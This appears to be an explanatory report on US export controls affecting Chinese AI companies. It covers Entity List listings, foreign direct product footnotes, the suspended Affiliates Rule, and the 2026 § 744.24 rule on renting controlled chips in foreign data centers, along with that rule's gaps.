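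A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its legal powers. Constitutional claims are difficult for foreign companies with no presence in the United States. Changji Esquel, a Xinjiang textile company that BIS had listed over forced labor, argued that BIS had exceeded its powers. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had violated a clear limit in the law.

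In 2021 the phone maker Xiaomi challenged the Pentagon's decision to put it on a separate list of companies with military ties. The Administrative Procedure Act applied to that decision, so a judge reviewed the evidence, which included an award the Chinese government had given Xiaomi's founder. The judge found the evidence inadequate and blocked the designation. A company on the Entity List has no comparable way to make a judge weigh the evidence.

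The government has a good reason to list companies without notice, since a company that knew it was about to be listed could stockpile American goods. When BIS listed Sophgo, it exempted only shipments already on their way, which had about a month to arrive. But the risk of stockpiling ends once BIS publishes the listing, so it doesn't explain why the company can't see the evidence afterwards. The better explanation is that some of the evidence comes from intelligence agencies, which would justify withholding parts of the file, though not necessarily all of it.

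### What a listing restricts

An entry like Sophgo's means that nobody may export, reexport or transfer any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, to the company without a license. An American firm needs a license to send Sophgo an office chair, and a German dealer needs one to sell it an American-made printer.

The license requirement applies whether the listed party is the buyer, the end user or a consignee, meaning a party that receives the goods along the way or at the end. If an unlisted university in China orders American laboratory equipment and has it delivered through a listed trading company, the seller needs a license.

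Some entries cover only certain items. License exceptions are almost never available to listed parties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the main exception as of July 2026 was for certain items that keep civilian aircraft safe, and it applied only to listed parties in India and Pakistan. A listing does not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries, because BIS has suspended its rule on majority-owned affiliates until January 10, 2027.

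BIS can license sales to parties on the Entity List, and has sometimes done so on a very large scale, although journalists often call the list a blacklist. In less than six months, BIS approved 113 licenses worth about $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in 2021. Actual sales may have been much lower, since a license permits a sale but doesn't require one.

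### What a listing leaves alone

The Entity List restricts what a listed party can receive. It doesn't stop an American company from buying the party's products, although other laws may. It also doesn't stop anyone from using software or AI models that the party has published. For example, a developer in Texas who downloads an open model from a listed Chinese company isn't exporting anything.

An American developer can also post a program on a public website, even if listed companies are sure to download it. The developer would need a license to send one of those companies an unpublished program.

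Buying from a listed company can still lead to an export. If an American firm buys a server from Sophgo and the server breaks, the firm needs a license to ship it back for repair, because everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, including foreign goods. The firm would also need a license to send Sophgo unpublished drawings of a part it wanted made. Under General Prohibition 10, the firm can't buy a chip from Sophgo if it knows that someone broke the export rules to make or deliver the chip.

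### Footnotes 1, 4 and 5

"All items subject to the EAR" usually excludes ordinary chips made in Taiwan without American parts, so a listed company could buy them freely. After BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, TSMC could keep making chips for it for more than a year.

BIS closed this gap in 2020 by adding a footnote to Huawei's entries. The footnote triggers a special version of the foreign direct product rule, which subjects many more foreign-made goods to the EAR when they are meant for Huawei. Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts how BIS used the same approach in 2022 against Chinese organizations involved in advanced computing. In December 2024, BIS added a version for chipmaking equipment.

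| Footnote | Main targets | Foreign-made goods it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Products of certain US chip, computer or telecom technology | § 734.9(e)(1) |
| 4 | Supercomputing and AI chip organizations in China | The same, plus products of certain US encryption technology | § 734.9(e)(2) |
| 5 | Chinese makers of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Certain chipmaking equipment | § 734.9(e)(3) |

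Footnotes 1 and 4 work in nearly the same way, but footnote 1 is more lenient. Suppliers of the foreign-made goods it covers can use license exceptions, and BIS considers applications case by case if the goods can support only telecom equipment below the 5G level. Footnote 4 makes neither allowance. (Footnote 3 applies to Russian and Belarusian military buyers.)

To see what footnote 4 adds, suppose Sophgo orders a simple chip for security cameras from a foundry in Taiwan. The foundry makes it on an old 40-nanometer process. Its computing power is far below the thresholds in 3A090, and it contains no American parts. Without the footnote, the foundry could ship it to Beijing without a US license. With the footnote, the analysis has four steps, the first two of which come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*:

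1. **How the foundry makes the chip.** The rule names 18 ECCNs for US technology and software. The foundry uses an American etching machine that is a product of such technology and is essential to production, so the chip meets this part of the test. Essential testing equipment would have the same effect.
2. **Who the chip is for.** The foundry knows that Sophgo is the purchaser. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR.
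3. **Whether it needs a license.** Section 744.11 requires one for sending the chip to any person in any country. The foundry would need a license even to send it to a packaging company in Malaysia that was working on Sophgo's order.
4. **How BIS reviews the application.** The foundry can't use a license exception, and Sophgo's entry sets a presumption of denial. BIS will probably refuse.

The rule can apply even when an order doesn't name Sophgo. If a Taiwanese camera company buys the chip for a circuit board that Sophgo has ordered, and the foundry knows this, the foundry needs a license. The rule also covers foreign-made goods that someone will use to develop or produce parts for Sophgo. A Japanese company might therefore need a license to sell a testing machine to an unlisted packager in Malaysia if it knew the packager would use the machine on Sophgo's chips.

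A distributor may not know what machines a foundry uses, so it can't easily tell whether the rule covers the chips it sells. BIS suggests asking the supplier for a certificate stating that the goods would be subject to the EAR if they went to a footnoted party. The certificate is voluntary and doesn't replace the distributor's own checks.

Footnote 4 makes little difference for the most powerful AI chips. An H200 is subject to the EAR wherever it is, so a listed company needs a license for it with or without a footnote. The footnote matters for the many ordinary foreign-made chips and other electronics that a company like Sophgo needs for its products.

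Footnote 5 covers fewer kinds of goods, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the test for it broadly. In the rule that created the footnote, BIS explained that the control reaches foreign equipment containing essential components, such as chips, that nobody could produce without US technology. Nearly all modern chipmaking machines contain such chips, so a machine can be covered even if its manufacturer used no American tools itself.

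The license requirement under footnote 5 depends on where the machine ships from and where the seller has its headquarters. BIS exempts most sales from a group of partner countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, home to the leading non-American toolmakers. A Dutch company shipping a machine from the Netherlands therefore needs no license under this footnote, while a Singaporean company shipping a similar machine from Singapore may need one. The exemption avoids a direct conflict with two allies, but it makes the control depend on their own export rules.

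### How the Entity List differs from other lists

BIS keeps two other lists of foreign parties that exporters often confuse with the Entity List, and the Treasury keeps a much stricter one.

| List | Reason for listing | Main effect on a US exporter | May a US company buy from the party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Conduct or risk contrary to US interests | License for most or all items | Yes |
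| Unverified List | BIS could not confirm that the party is a legitimate buyer | No license exceptions, and extra paperwork | Yes |
| Military End-User List | Ties to the military in China, Russia or certain other countries | License for a specified set of items | Yes |
| Treasury's list of blocked persons | Sanctions, for example over terrorism or weapons programs | Nearly all dealings prohibited | No |

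The Unverified List is the mildest of the lists. BIS uses it when it can't complete a check on a buyer, for example because it can't find the buyer at its stated address. Exporters can still ship goods that need no license, but they must first get a signed statement from the buyer about how it will use them. If the buyer's government keeps preventing a check, the End-User Review Committee can move the buyer to the Entity List.

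The same committee runs the Military End-User List, with the same voting rules. A listing does not cover most EAR99 goods, so a listed Chinese aircraft company could still buy American office furniture without a license. The list is not meant to be complete, and a seller who knows that an unlisted Chinese buyer is a military end user still needs a license for the items a listing would cover.

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control enforces blocking sanctions, which freeze a blocked party's property in the United States and bar Americans from buying from the party, paying it or providing it with services. The sanctions automatically extend to any company at least 50 percent owned by blocked parties.

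Blocking sanctions mainly bind Americans, whatever they are trading, while the Entity List binds anyone in the world who handles an item subject to the EAR. A Japanese company selling purely Japanese goods to a blocked party may be outside the Treasury's direct authority if the deal has no American connection. But if the same company resells an American laptop to Sophgo without a license, it violates the EAR even if no American takes part in the sale.

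## Chinese AI companies on the Entity List and the problem of subsidiaries

BIS has listed Chinese companies from nearly every part of the AI industry. At first it cited sanctions violations and human rights abuses, but since 2022 it has mostly cited military reasons.

| Date | Companies | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Huawei and 68 affiliates | Alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran |
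| October 2019 | Surveillance and speech recognition firms, including SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and iFlytek | Repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang |
| December 2022 | Cambricon and other AI chip companies | Close ties to government bodies that support the Chinese military |
| March 2023 | Inspur Group, a server maker | Acquiring US goods for military modernization |
| October 2023 | Chip designers Biren and Moore Threads | Chips that could be useful for advanced weapons and surveillance |
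| January 2025 | Zhipu, a model developer, and Sophgo, a chip designer | AI research that helps the military; advanced chips and possible diversion to Huawei |
| March 2025 | Six Inspur subsidiaries | Contributing to supercomputers for military use |
| November 2026 | Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia | Risk of diverting advanced chips |

Zhipu was apparently the first company that BIS listed mainly for developing large language models. The Federal Register (2025) notice explains the listing of Zhipu and nine related companies in one sentence, saying that they advance China's military modernization "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It doesn't name a military project or customer, so the explanation could apply to many Chinese AI laboratories. Two months later BIS also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence,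 a research institute that publishes open models.

### A chip designer and a model developer after listing

Cambricon designs AI chips but has no factory. BIS put it on the Entity List with footnote 4, so a foundry that uses American tools needs a license to make almost any chip for it. TSMC had made Cambricon's earlier 7-nanometer chips. After the listing, Cambricon turned to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that only about 20 percent of the dies SMIC made for Cambricon's latest chips worked. That low yield uses up capacity on production lines that Huawei also needs.

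Cambricon survived and eventually prospered. Its revenue was about 730 million yuan in 2022 and slightly less in 2023, then reached 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 alone. It raised about 4 billion yuan from investors that October. US controls on Nvidia's chips probably helped, because Chinese customers who could no longer buy them needed another supplier. Being on the Entity List limited the number and quality of chips Cambricon could make much more than its ability to find buyers or raise money. Moore Threads and Biren also raised large sums on the stock market, in December 2025 and January 2026 respectively.

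Zhipu called its own listing baseless and said it would "not have a substantial impact" on the business, according to Bloomberg (2025). It had an obvious reason to reassure customers, but its record since then mostly supports the statement:

- **Fundraising.** Zhipu had raised about $410 million in December 2024. Within about two months of the listing, state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested roughly another $250 million, and a share sale in Hong Kong in January 2026 raised about $560 million.
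- **Releases.** Zhipu published the weights of GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and of the much larger GLM-5 in February 2026.
- **Suppliers.** In January 2026 it released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips.

Zhipu's move to Huawei's chips is weak evidence that the listing mattered. As Bloomberg noted, the general chip controls already kept Zhipu from buying the best American hardware, and Chinese developers that BIS hadn't listed were adapting their models to domestic chips too. In BIS's view, Huawei would need a license to supply its AI chips to Zhipu, but BIS can hardly enforce that requirement inside China.

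A listing affects chip designers and model developers so differently because of what each has to buy. A chip designer can't sell a chip until a foundry makes it, and only a handful of foundries can make advanced chips. A model developer needs computing power, which it can rent. About 70 percent of Zhipu's research spending in 2024 went to computing services. The server owner buys the hardware, and the exporter may not know who will rent it later. A listing also doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model weights Zhipu has published.

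Unlike Sophgo's Entity List entries from the same day, Zhipu's don't have footnote 4, so a foreign company can still sell Zhipu ordinary foreign-made electronics that aren't otherwise subject to the EAR.

A listing does more harm the more a developer relies on buying hardware for its own data centers. Unlisted Chinese companies can buy some weaker Nvidia products without a license and can receive licensed H200s, but a listed company needs a license for both and faces a presumption of denial.

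### The Inspur subsidiaries

A listing can also fail because it names the wrong part of a company. In March 2023, BIS listed Inspur Group, then the world's third-largest supplier of data center servers, but the entry did not name its publicly traded subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information. Freifeld reported for Reuters that month that the subsidiary had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021.

Under BIS's "legally distinct" standard, a listing covered a company's branches in the same country, even those that used another name, because a branch is legally part of the company. It did not cover subsidiaries with their own legal identity. SenseTime relied on this distinction in 2021, when it told investors in its Hong Kong share sale that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing company.

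Inspur's suppliers were unsure whether they had to stop supplying its subsidiaries, and the Commerce Department said it was reviewing Inspur's entry, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. BIS listed six of the subsidiaries on March 25, 2025, more than two years after it listed the parent. The six are Inspur Electronic Information, four other companies listed under China, and Inspur Taiwan (Federal Register, 2025).

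Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* reports that the group had used some of these subsidiaries to get around the 2023 listing. Reuters could not determine whether American companies had kept selling to them, and Nvidia declined to comment. Inspur Electronic Information's revenue rose by about 74 percent in 2024, to roughly 115 billion yuan, which would have been difficult without American processors. But its sales kept growing quickly in the first half of 2025, after its own listing, possibly because it had large stocks of parts, so sales figures alone can't show how much it had gained from being left off the list until then.

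The gap mattered most for goods below the chip thresholds. The most powerful AI chips already needed a license for any buyer in China, so an unlisted Inspur subsidiary could not buy an H100 without one. It could buy ordinary server processors and, at various times, the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China.

### The Affiliates Rule and its 50 percent test

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close the gap for every listed company at once with its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule extended a listing to any foreign company that listed parties own at least 50 percent of, directly or indirectly. BIS explained that listed companies could create new firms to deceive exporters, and that adding those firms one at a time took considerable effort. By August 2020, for example, it had listed about 150 Huawei affiliates by name.

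The rule adds up the stakes of all listed owners. In BIS's own example, two listed companies own shares in an unlisted one:

- Company A owns 35 percent of Company C. A's entry requires a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial.
- Company B owns 15 percent of C. B's entry requires a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, with case-by-case review.

Together, A and B own exactly 50 percent of C, so the rule covers C. A's terms apply because they are stricter, and they would still apply if A owned 15 percent and B owned 35. If C owns half of Company D, the rule covers D as well. A and B's combined indirect share of D is only 25 percent, but the test is whether D's owner is covered, so the restrictions pass down the chain in full.

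If B sells one percentage point of its stake, C drops to 49 percent and the automatic restrictions on both C and D end. BIS addressed this abrupt cutoff by treating a large minority stake as a red flag that the exporter must investigate before shipping.

| Buyer | Affiliates Rule in force | Affiliates Rule suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Branch of a listed company in the same country | License | License |
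| Subsidiary, wholly owned by a listed company | License | No license because of ownership |
| Joint venture, listed owners with 35% and 15% | License, on the stricter owner's terms | No license because of ownership |
| Joint venture, listed owners with 35% and 14% | No automatic requirement, but a red flag | No license because of ownership |

An owner's footnotes also pass down to the company it owns a share of. If B is a chip designer with footnote 4, a foreign foundry might need a license to make even a simple chip for C, because B owns 15 percent of C. The rule doesn't extend entries that consist only of an address, since many unrelated companies may register at the same office.

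BIS borrowed the 50 percent standard from the Treasury's blocking sanctions and argued that exporters already had experience with it. But few of China's big technology groups are under blocking sanctions, so many exporters had never needed to trace the ownership of their Chinese customers. BIS acknowledged that the government's screening list would no longer name every restricted company. An exporter who cannot find out what share a listed company owns has to resolve the question, find a license exception or apply for a license. Exporters who get it wrong can be liable even if the mistake was honest.

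BIS asked for comments on whether to lower the 50 percent ownership threshold. A lower threshold would cover more companies but cost exporters more. A company below the threshold can still be listed by name, and one above it can ask for an exclusion if it poses no significant risk of diversion.

### Two suspensions

The rule was in force for only six weeks, and a temporary license allowed some transactions with affiliates to continue throughout. On October 9, 2025, China announced new controls on rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers depend on, including a 50 percent rule for subsidiaries of companies on China's control lists. At the end of that month, the two governments agreed to a truce, and each suspended its measures. Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025) linked the American suspension to the trade talks.

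The suspension began on November 10, 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the rule to return automatically a year later, and estimated that BIS would receive 245 fewer license applications during the suspension. That number is small because most exporters would probably drop a restricted customer rather than apply for a license that BIS was likely to refuse.

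On November 5, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed an extension of the rule's suspension through January 10, 2027, without explaining why it had chosen two months. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the truce. The legally distinct standard therefore still applied in early December 2026, and a company's listing did not cover its subsidiaries unless BIS had named them. Exporters still need a license if they know that goods sold to an unlisted subsidiary will go on to the listed parent.

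### DeepSeek and the unpublished listings

The truce also affected new listings. DeepSeek, whose low-cost model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, is not on the Entity List, although the End-User Review Committee approved it for listing that year. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) reported in June that the committee had also approved listing the memory chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the Commerce Department had not published the decisions. One source said at least 75 of the companies were Chinese entities working on advanced chips, chipmaking equipment or AI models. Exporters face no new license requirement until BIS publishes an entry.

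The case for listing DeepSeek rests largely on a senior State Department official's claims to Reuters in 2025 that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced chips illegally through shell companies in Southeast Asia. These claims went beyond anything BIS published about Zhipu. In December 2025, John Moolenaar and other Republican lawmakers asked the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to its separate list of companies with military ties.

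According to Reuters' sources, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared it would escalate tensions with Beijing. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said the pause showed that trade policy was "overshadowing" a critical national security tool. BIS replied that it used many tools against bad actors, including the Entity List. China's control of rare earths gave the administration a real reason for caution, but that reason is separate from whether DeepSeek meets the legal standard for listing.

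The delay may have done more harm where the companies were obscure. An American supplier can easily find out about the accusations against DeepSeek. It is less likely to know that a small trading firm has supplied parts for Russian drones or sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, as some of the companies in the unpublished listings allegedly did.

Asked about the Reuters report, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian urged the United States to stop politicizing and "weaponizing" trade and technology. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who called the reported delay a positive signal for US-China relations. DeepSeek and CXMT could not be reached for comment.

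### The accusation of training on American models

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, the name Zhipu now uses. The agencies described distillation as a legitimate technique in general, but said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from models such as Claude and GPT, broken the American companies' terms of use and hidden behind proxy services. They said the Chinese government was likely aware of this. Reuters later reported that in July talks with the United States, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

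No listing for distillation appears to have followed by early December. Zhipu had been on the list since January 2025, for a different reason. Of the other five companies, only Alibaba was connected to a new listing. On November 23, BIS added its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, along with Megaspeed, over the risk of chip diversion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Apex had paid Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and that Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week. A person close to Alibaba described the payment as a deposit for rented computing power, which is normal in that business. Alibaba said Apex had "never diverted" restricted chips and would seek "all legal avenues" to defend itself.

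Alibaba itself remains off the Entity List. If the Affiliates Rule returned, it would not change that, because it extends restrictions from owners to the companies they own, never from a subsidiary to its parent. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Pentagon did name Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies in June 2026, a description both strongly rejected.

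BIS could probably list a company over distillation, because the legal test for listing is broad. But a listing would do little to stop the practice. BIS has generally treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export, and the companies allegedly used proxies to get around bans that American developers had already imposed. A listing would mainly punish a company by making hardware harder to buy. The punishment might be mild for a developer that rents most of its computing power. It would be much heavier for Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, but BIS had approved sales of advanced American chips to Alibaba only months before the advisory.

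## Renting controlled chips in foreign data centers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that needed a license to buy H100s could generally rent them in Japan or Malaysia without one. The customer uploads its program and data to a data center over the internet and downloads the result, such as a trained model, while the chips stay in the data center. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that want to get around the controls on physical chips.

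### Why renting was not an export

In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS concluded that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An advisory opinion is a written answer to a question about how the EAR apply. The EAR control commodities, software and technology, and BIS reasoned that a company renting out computer time sends its customer none of these. A customer who moves controlled technical data to or from the server can be making an export, but the customer is then the exporter, not the company renting out the computer time.

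BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. It took a similar view of programs that run on American servers. A foreign user can operate such a program remotely without triggering an export, as long as the user can't download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology. Companies that offer AI models through an API, which lets other programs use the models, have relied on the same reasoning.

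The distinction between a machine and its services works well for most equipment. A foreign customer who rents time on an American machine tool still has to import the parts the tool makes, and export controls can apply to those parts. A data center's product is information, which the customer can download anywhere, and no entry on the Commerce Control List now covers AI model weights. Renting a chip therefore gives an AI developer nearly everything that owning it would.

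Renting also weakened the Entity List. BIS listed the speech recognition company iFlytek in 2019, which restricted what the company could receive. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes how iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100s through cloud providers and other third parties, which let it use the chips without receiving them.

Later rentals were much larger. In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on about 300 rented servers. That November it reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center whose customer was a Shanghai AI company, INF Tech.

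### Partial measures before November 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. These "know your customer" rules would give the government information about rentals without prohibiting any. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) still described them as a proposal that December, and Commerce doesn't appear to have made them final since.

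On May 13, 2025, BIS warned in a policy statement that sellers might need a license to supply chips to a data center if they knew the operator would use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The warning also covered operators that already had the chips and later began such work, and Americans who helped with it.

However, the statement relied on older controls on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. A seller needed a license only if it also knew that the model would be used for one of those purposes. The warning did not cover a Chinese company that trained an ordinary chatbot in Malaysia, or one that only ran a finished model.

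In January 2026 BIS published a policy in the Federal Register on the H200s it was prepared to license for China. The policy requires the Chinese recipient to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties, such as those on the Entity List, from using the chips remotely. BIS restricted rentals in the rest of the world ten months later.

The same month, on January 12, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' remote access, through the internet or a cloud service, to items subject to the EAR. BIS could then control the rental itself. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, Wise (2026) told cloud companies to expect to verify customers and document individual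 transactions.

The bill has bipartisan support in the Senate. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* lists David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons as sponsors of a companion version. As of early December 2026, the Senate does not appear to have passed either version, so the bill is not law.

### What § 744.24 requires

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS introduced a new control, § 744.24 of the EAR, which took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license to export, reexport or transfer controlled chips to a data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to certain customers. The rule relies on BIS's existing authority over the chips and doesn't redefine renting as an export. Wiley concludes that it narrows the 2009 position considerably without entirely overturning it.

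A seller has to establish several facts about a sale:

1. **The items.** The control covers processors in 3A090, computers in 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. It leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also leaves out weaker processors such as Nvidia's L20, which are not in 3A090.
2. **The customers.** The control applies if the data center will serve companies that are headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is. The Bureau of Industry and Security includes both direct and indirect access, so putting a reseller between the data center and the Chinese company does not avoid the requirement.
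3. **The volume.** Such customers must have access to more than 12 million TPP in total.
4. **The use.** Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, are exempt.
5. **The seller's knowledge.** The seller must have "knowledge" of the intended use, in the EAR's broad sense, at the time of the transaction. BIS expects sellers to investigate who owns and controls the data center's customers.

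The BIS rule covers data centers "wherever located" outside the United States. The arms-embargoed country is where the customer or its parent has its headquarters. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the restrictions as applying to data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing its chips between neighboring buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest. If any customer's work can run on any chip, a company may have difficulty showing how much computing power its Chinese customers can use.

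The EAR's usual de minimis percentages don't apply, so if a foreign company builds American chips into a larger system, the chips remain subject to the control even if they are a small part of the system's value. This will probably matter only occasionally, because the chips usually account for much of an AI server's price.

The table shows how the rule applies to new shipments of chips, assuming that no customer is on the Entity List and that the seller knows the facts.

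| Chips and customers | License under § 744.24? |
|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Japan for one Chinese company | No |
| 400 H100s each for two Chinese companies in the same Japanese data center | Yes |
| 700 H100s for Chinese companies in each of two linked data centers | Yes |
| 700 H100s for Chinese companies in each of two unlinked data centers | No |
| 5,000 H100s in Japan for a Chinese retailer's recommendations | No |
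| 5,000 L20s in Japan for a Chinese AI developer | No |
| 5,000 H100s in Virginia for a Chinese AI developer | No |

If a sale to a company that plans to rent out the chips needs a license, BIS reviews the application case by case. It is stricter when a Chinese company wants to buy the chips itself. A Chinese company that wants to buy H200s for its own data center in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial, while a Malaysian company that wants to buy the same chips and rent them to the Chinese company does not. One possible justification is that the Malaysian company can cut off access later, although the Chinese company can do the same work with the chips until then.

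### The threshold in chips and training runs

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of computing power by the standards of AI developers. The table shows how many chips an operator can make available to Chinese customers before exceeding that limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Largest number within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
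| B300 | About 54,000 | About 222 |

Both rentals that The Wall Street Journal described would have exceeded the threshold. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each held eight H100s, they had about 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold. The 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia had at least 80 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold.

Because the threshold is fixed, operators will reach it with fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia sells many of its Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and an operator can rent out at most four racks of B200-class chips without a license. Rubin, the next generation, also comes in racks of 72, and Nvidia's advertised speeds imply 10 to 14.4 million TPP per rack. Depending on which speed counts, a single rack might need a license.

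Leading developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, so comparisons with their training runs rely on estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. A well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of an H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that rate, 758 H100s would need more than 50 years to train Grok 4. Finishing in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s, roughly 190 times the threshold. The largest training runs of late 2026 are probably larger.

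The threshold is much less restrictive for an efficient developer that is not trying to match the largest training runs. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about two months on its 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. It would have taken about five months on 758 chips, the most that the new rule allows without a license. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model like V3, which was among the best open models of late 2024, on rented chips that need no license under § 744.24.

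A threshold ten times higher would still have caught every serious attempt at frontier training, but BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, and a few hundred chips can serve many users. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small rentals. However, it requires suppliers to apply for licenses to serve foreign branches of Chinese banks or carmakers that rent a thousand chips for ordinary commercial work.

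### Chips that are already abroad

Chinese companies rent many chips that were made long before November 2026. The rule covers these chips if their use changes. For example, if a Japanese operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2024 for local customers and now wants to rent them all to a Chinese developer, it needs a license because the change counts as an in-country transfer. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even if the company holding the chips took no part in the original sale.

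If the operator was already serving the Chinese developer before the rule, its use of the chips hasn't changed. BIS gave such operators 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. The license must be issued by then, and the interagency review can take 90 days, so an operator that applied in December could miss the deadline because of the review alone.

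An operator that continues without a license may "face future export restrictions". The wording suggests that BIS is less sure of its power to punish a company for continuing an existing service than of its power to stop that company's next delivery. Losing access to Nvidia would be a severe penalty for an operator that plans to expand or replace its chips every few years, but a much milder one for an operator that expects to close when its current chips wear out.

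### Hidden customers and divided rentals

Renting through a shell company can be easier than buying through one. A seller of servers has a delivery address, which US officials can visit to check whether the servers are there. A cloud customer needs only an account and a way to pay. If a Chinese developer rents through a Singapore company that conceals its owner, the rule still requires a license in principle, but the seller violates it only if it knew of the arrangement or ignored strong signs of it.

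The seller, whether Nvidia or a server maker, also deals with the data center operator rather than the tenants, and the operator may not want to name them. Sellers will probably ask operators to promise in their contracts that they will stay below the threshold. Such a promise gives the seller some protection and makes the operator easier to blame, but it doesn't help anyone detect a tenant who lies to the operator. Operators' promises may also be unreliable. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, notes that the Singapore company Megaspeed is itself suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies.

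The recommender exception creates a similar problem. ByteDance could rent 5,000 H100s in Japan to rank TikTok videos without anyone needing a license under § 744.24. If it moved 1,000 of them to training a chatbot, their combined performance of about 15.8 million TPP would exceed the threshold. The same chips can do both jobs, and cloud companies generally don't inspect what their customers run. They could look at indirect signs, such as how much data the chips exchange, but recommender systems increasingly resemble language models, which makes the two uses harder to tell apart.

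A developer could also stay within the law by dividing its work among data centers. Renting 700 H100s at each of ten unlinked data centers would give it 7,000 chips, about nine times the threshold, without triggering a license requirement. Slow connections between distant sites would make it awkward to train one large model this way, but researchers have found ways to exchange data less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model using computers on three continents, though that model was tiny compared with frontier models.

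The developer might also link the data centers by joining its rentals into one system. BIS's definition seems to describe how the operators connect their sites, and it is less clear how it applies if only the tenant connects them. Dividing the work is much easier when the sites don't need a connection. Ten sites can each answer different users' questions, test different experimental models or produce training data for a model that the developer will train in China. The rule is therefore better at preventing one large training run than at limiting the total computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

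### Servers inside the United States

The largest gap is inside the United States. A chip sold to a data center in Virginia isn't exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country, so § 744.24 doesn't apply, no matter how many Chinese customers the data center has. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. American companies still may not knowingly help a customer develop weapons of mass destruction or support Chinese military intelligence, but no comparable control applies to ordinary commercial AI training.

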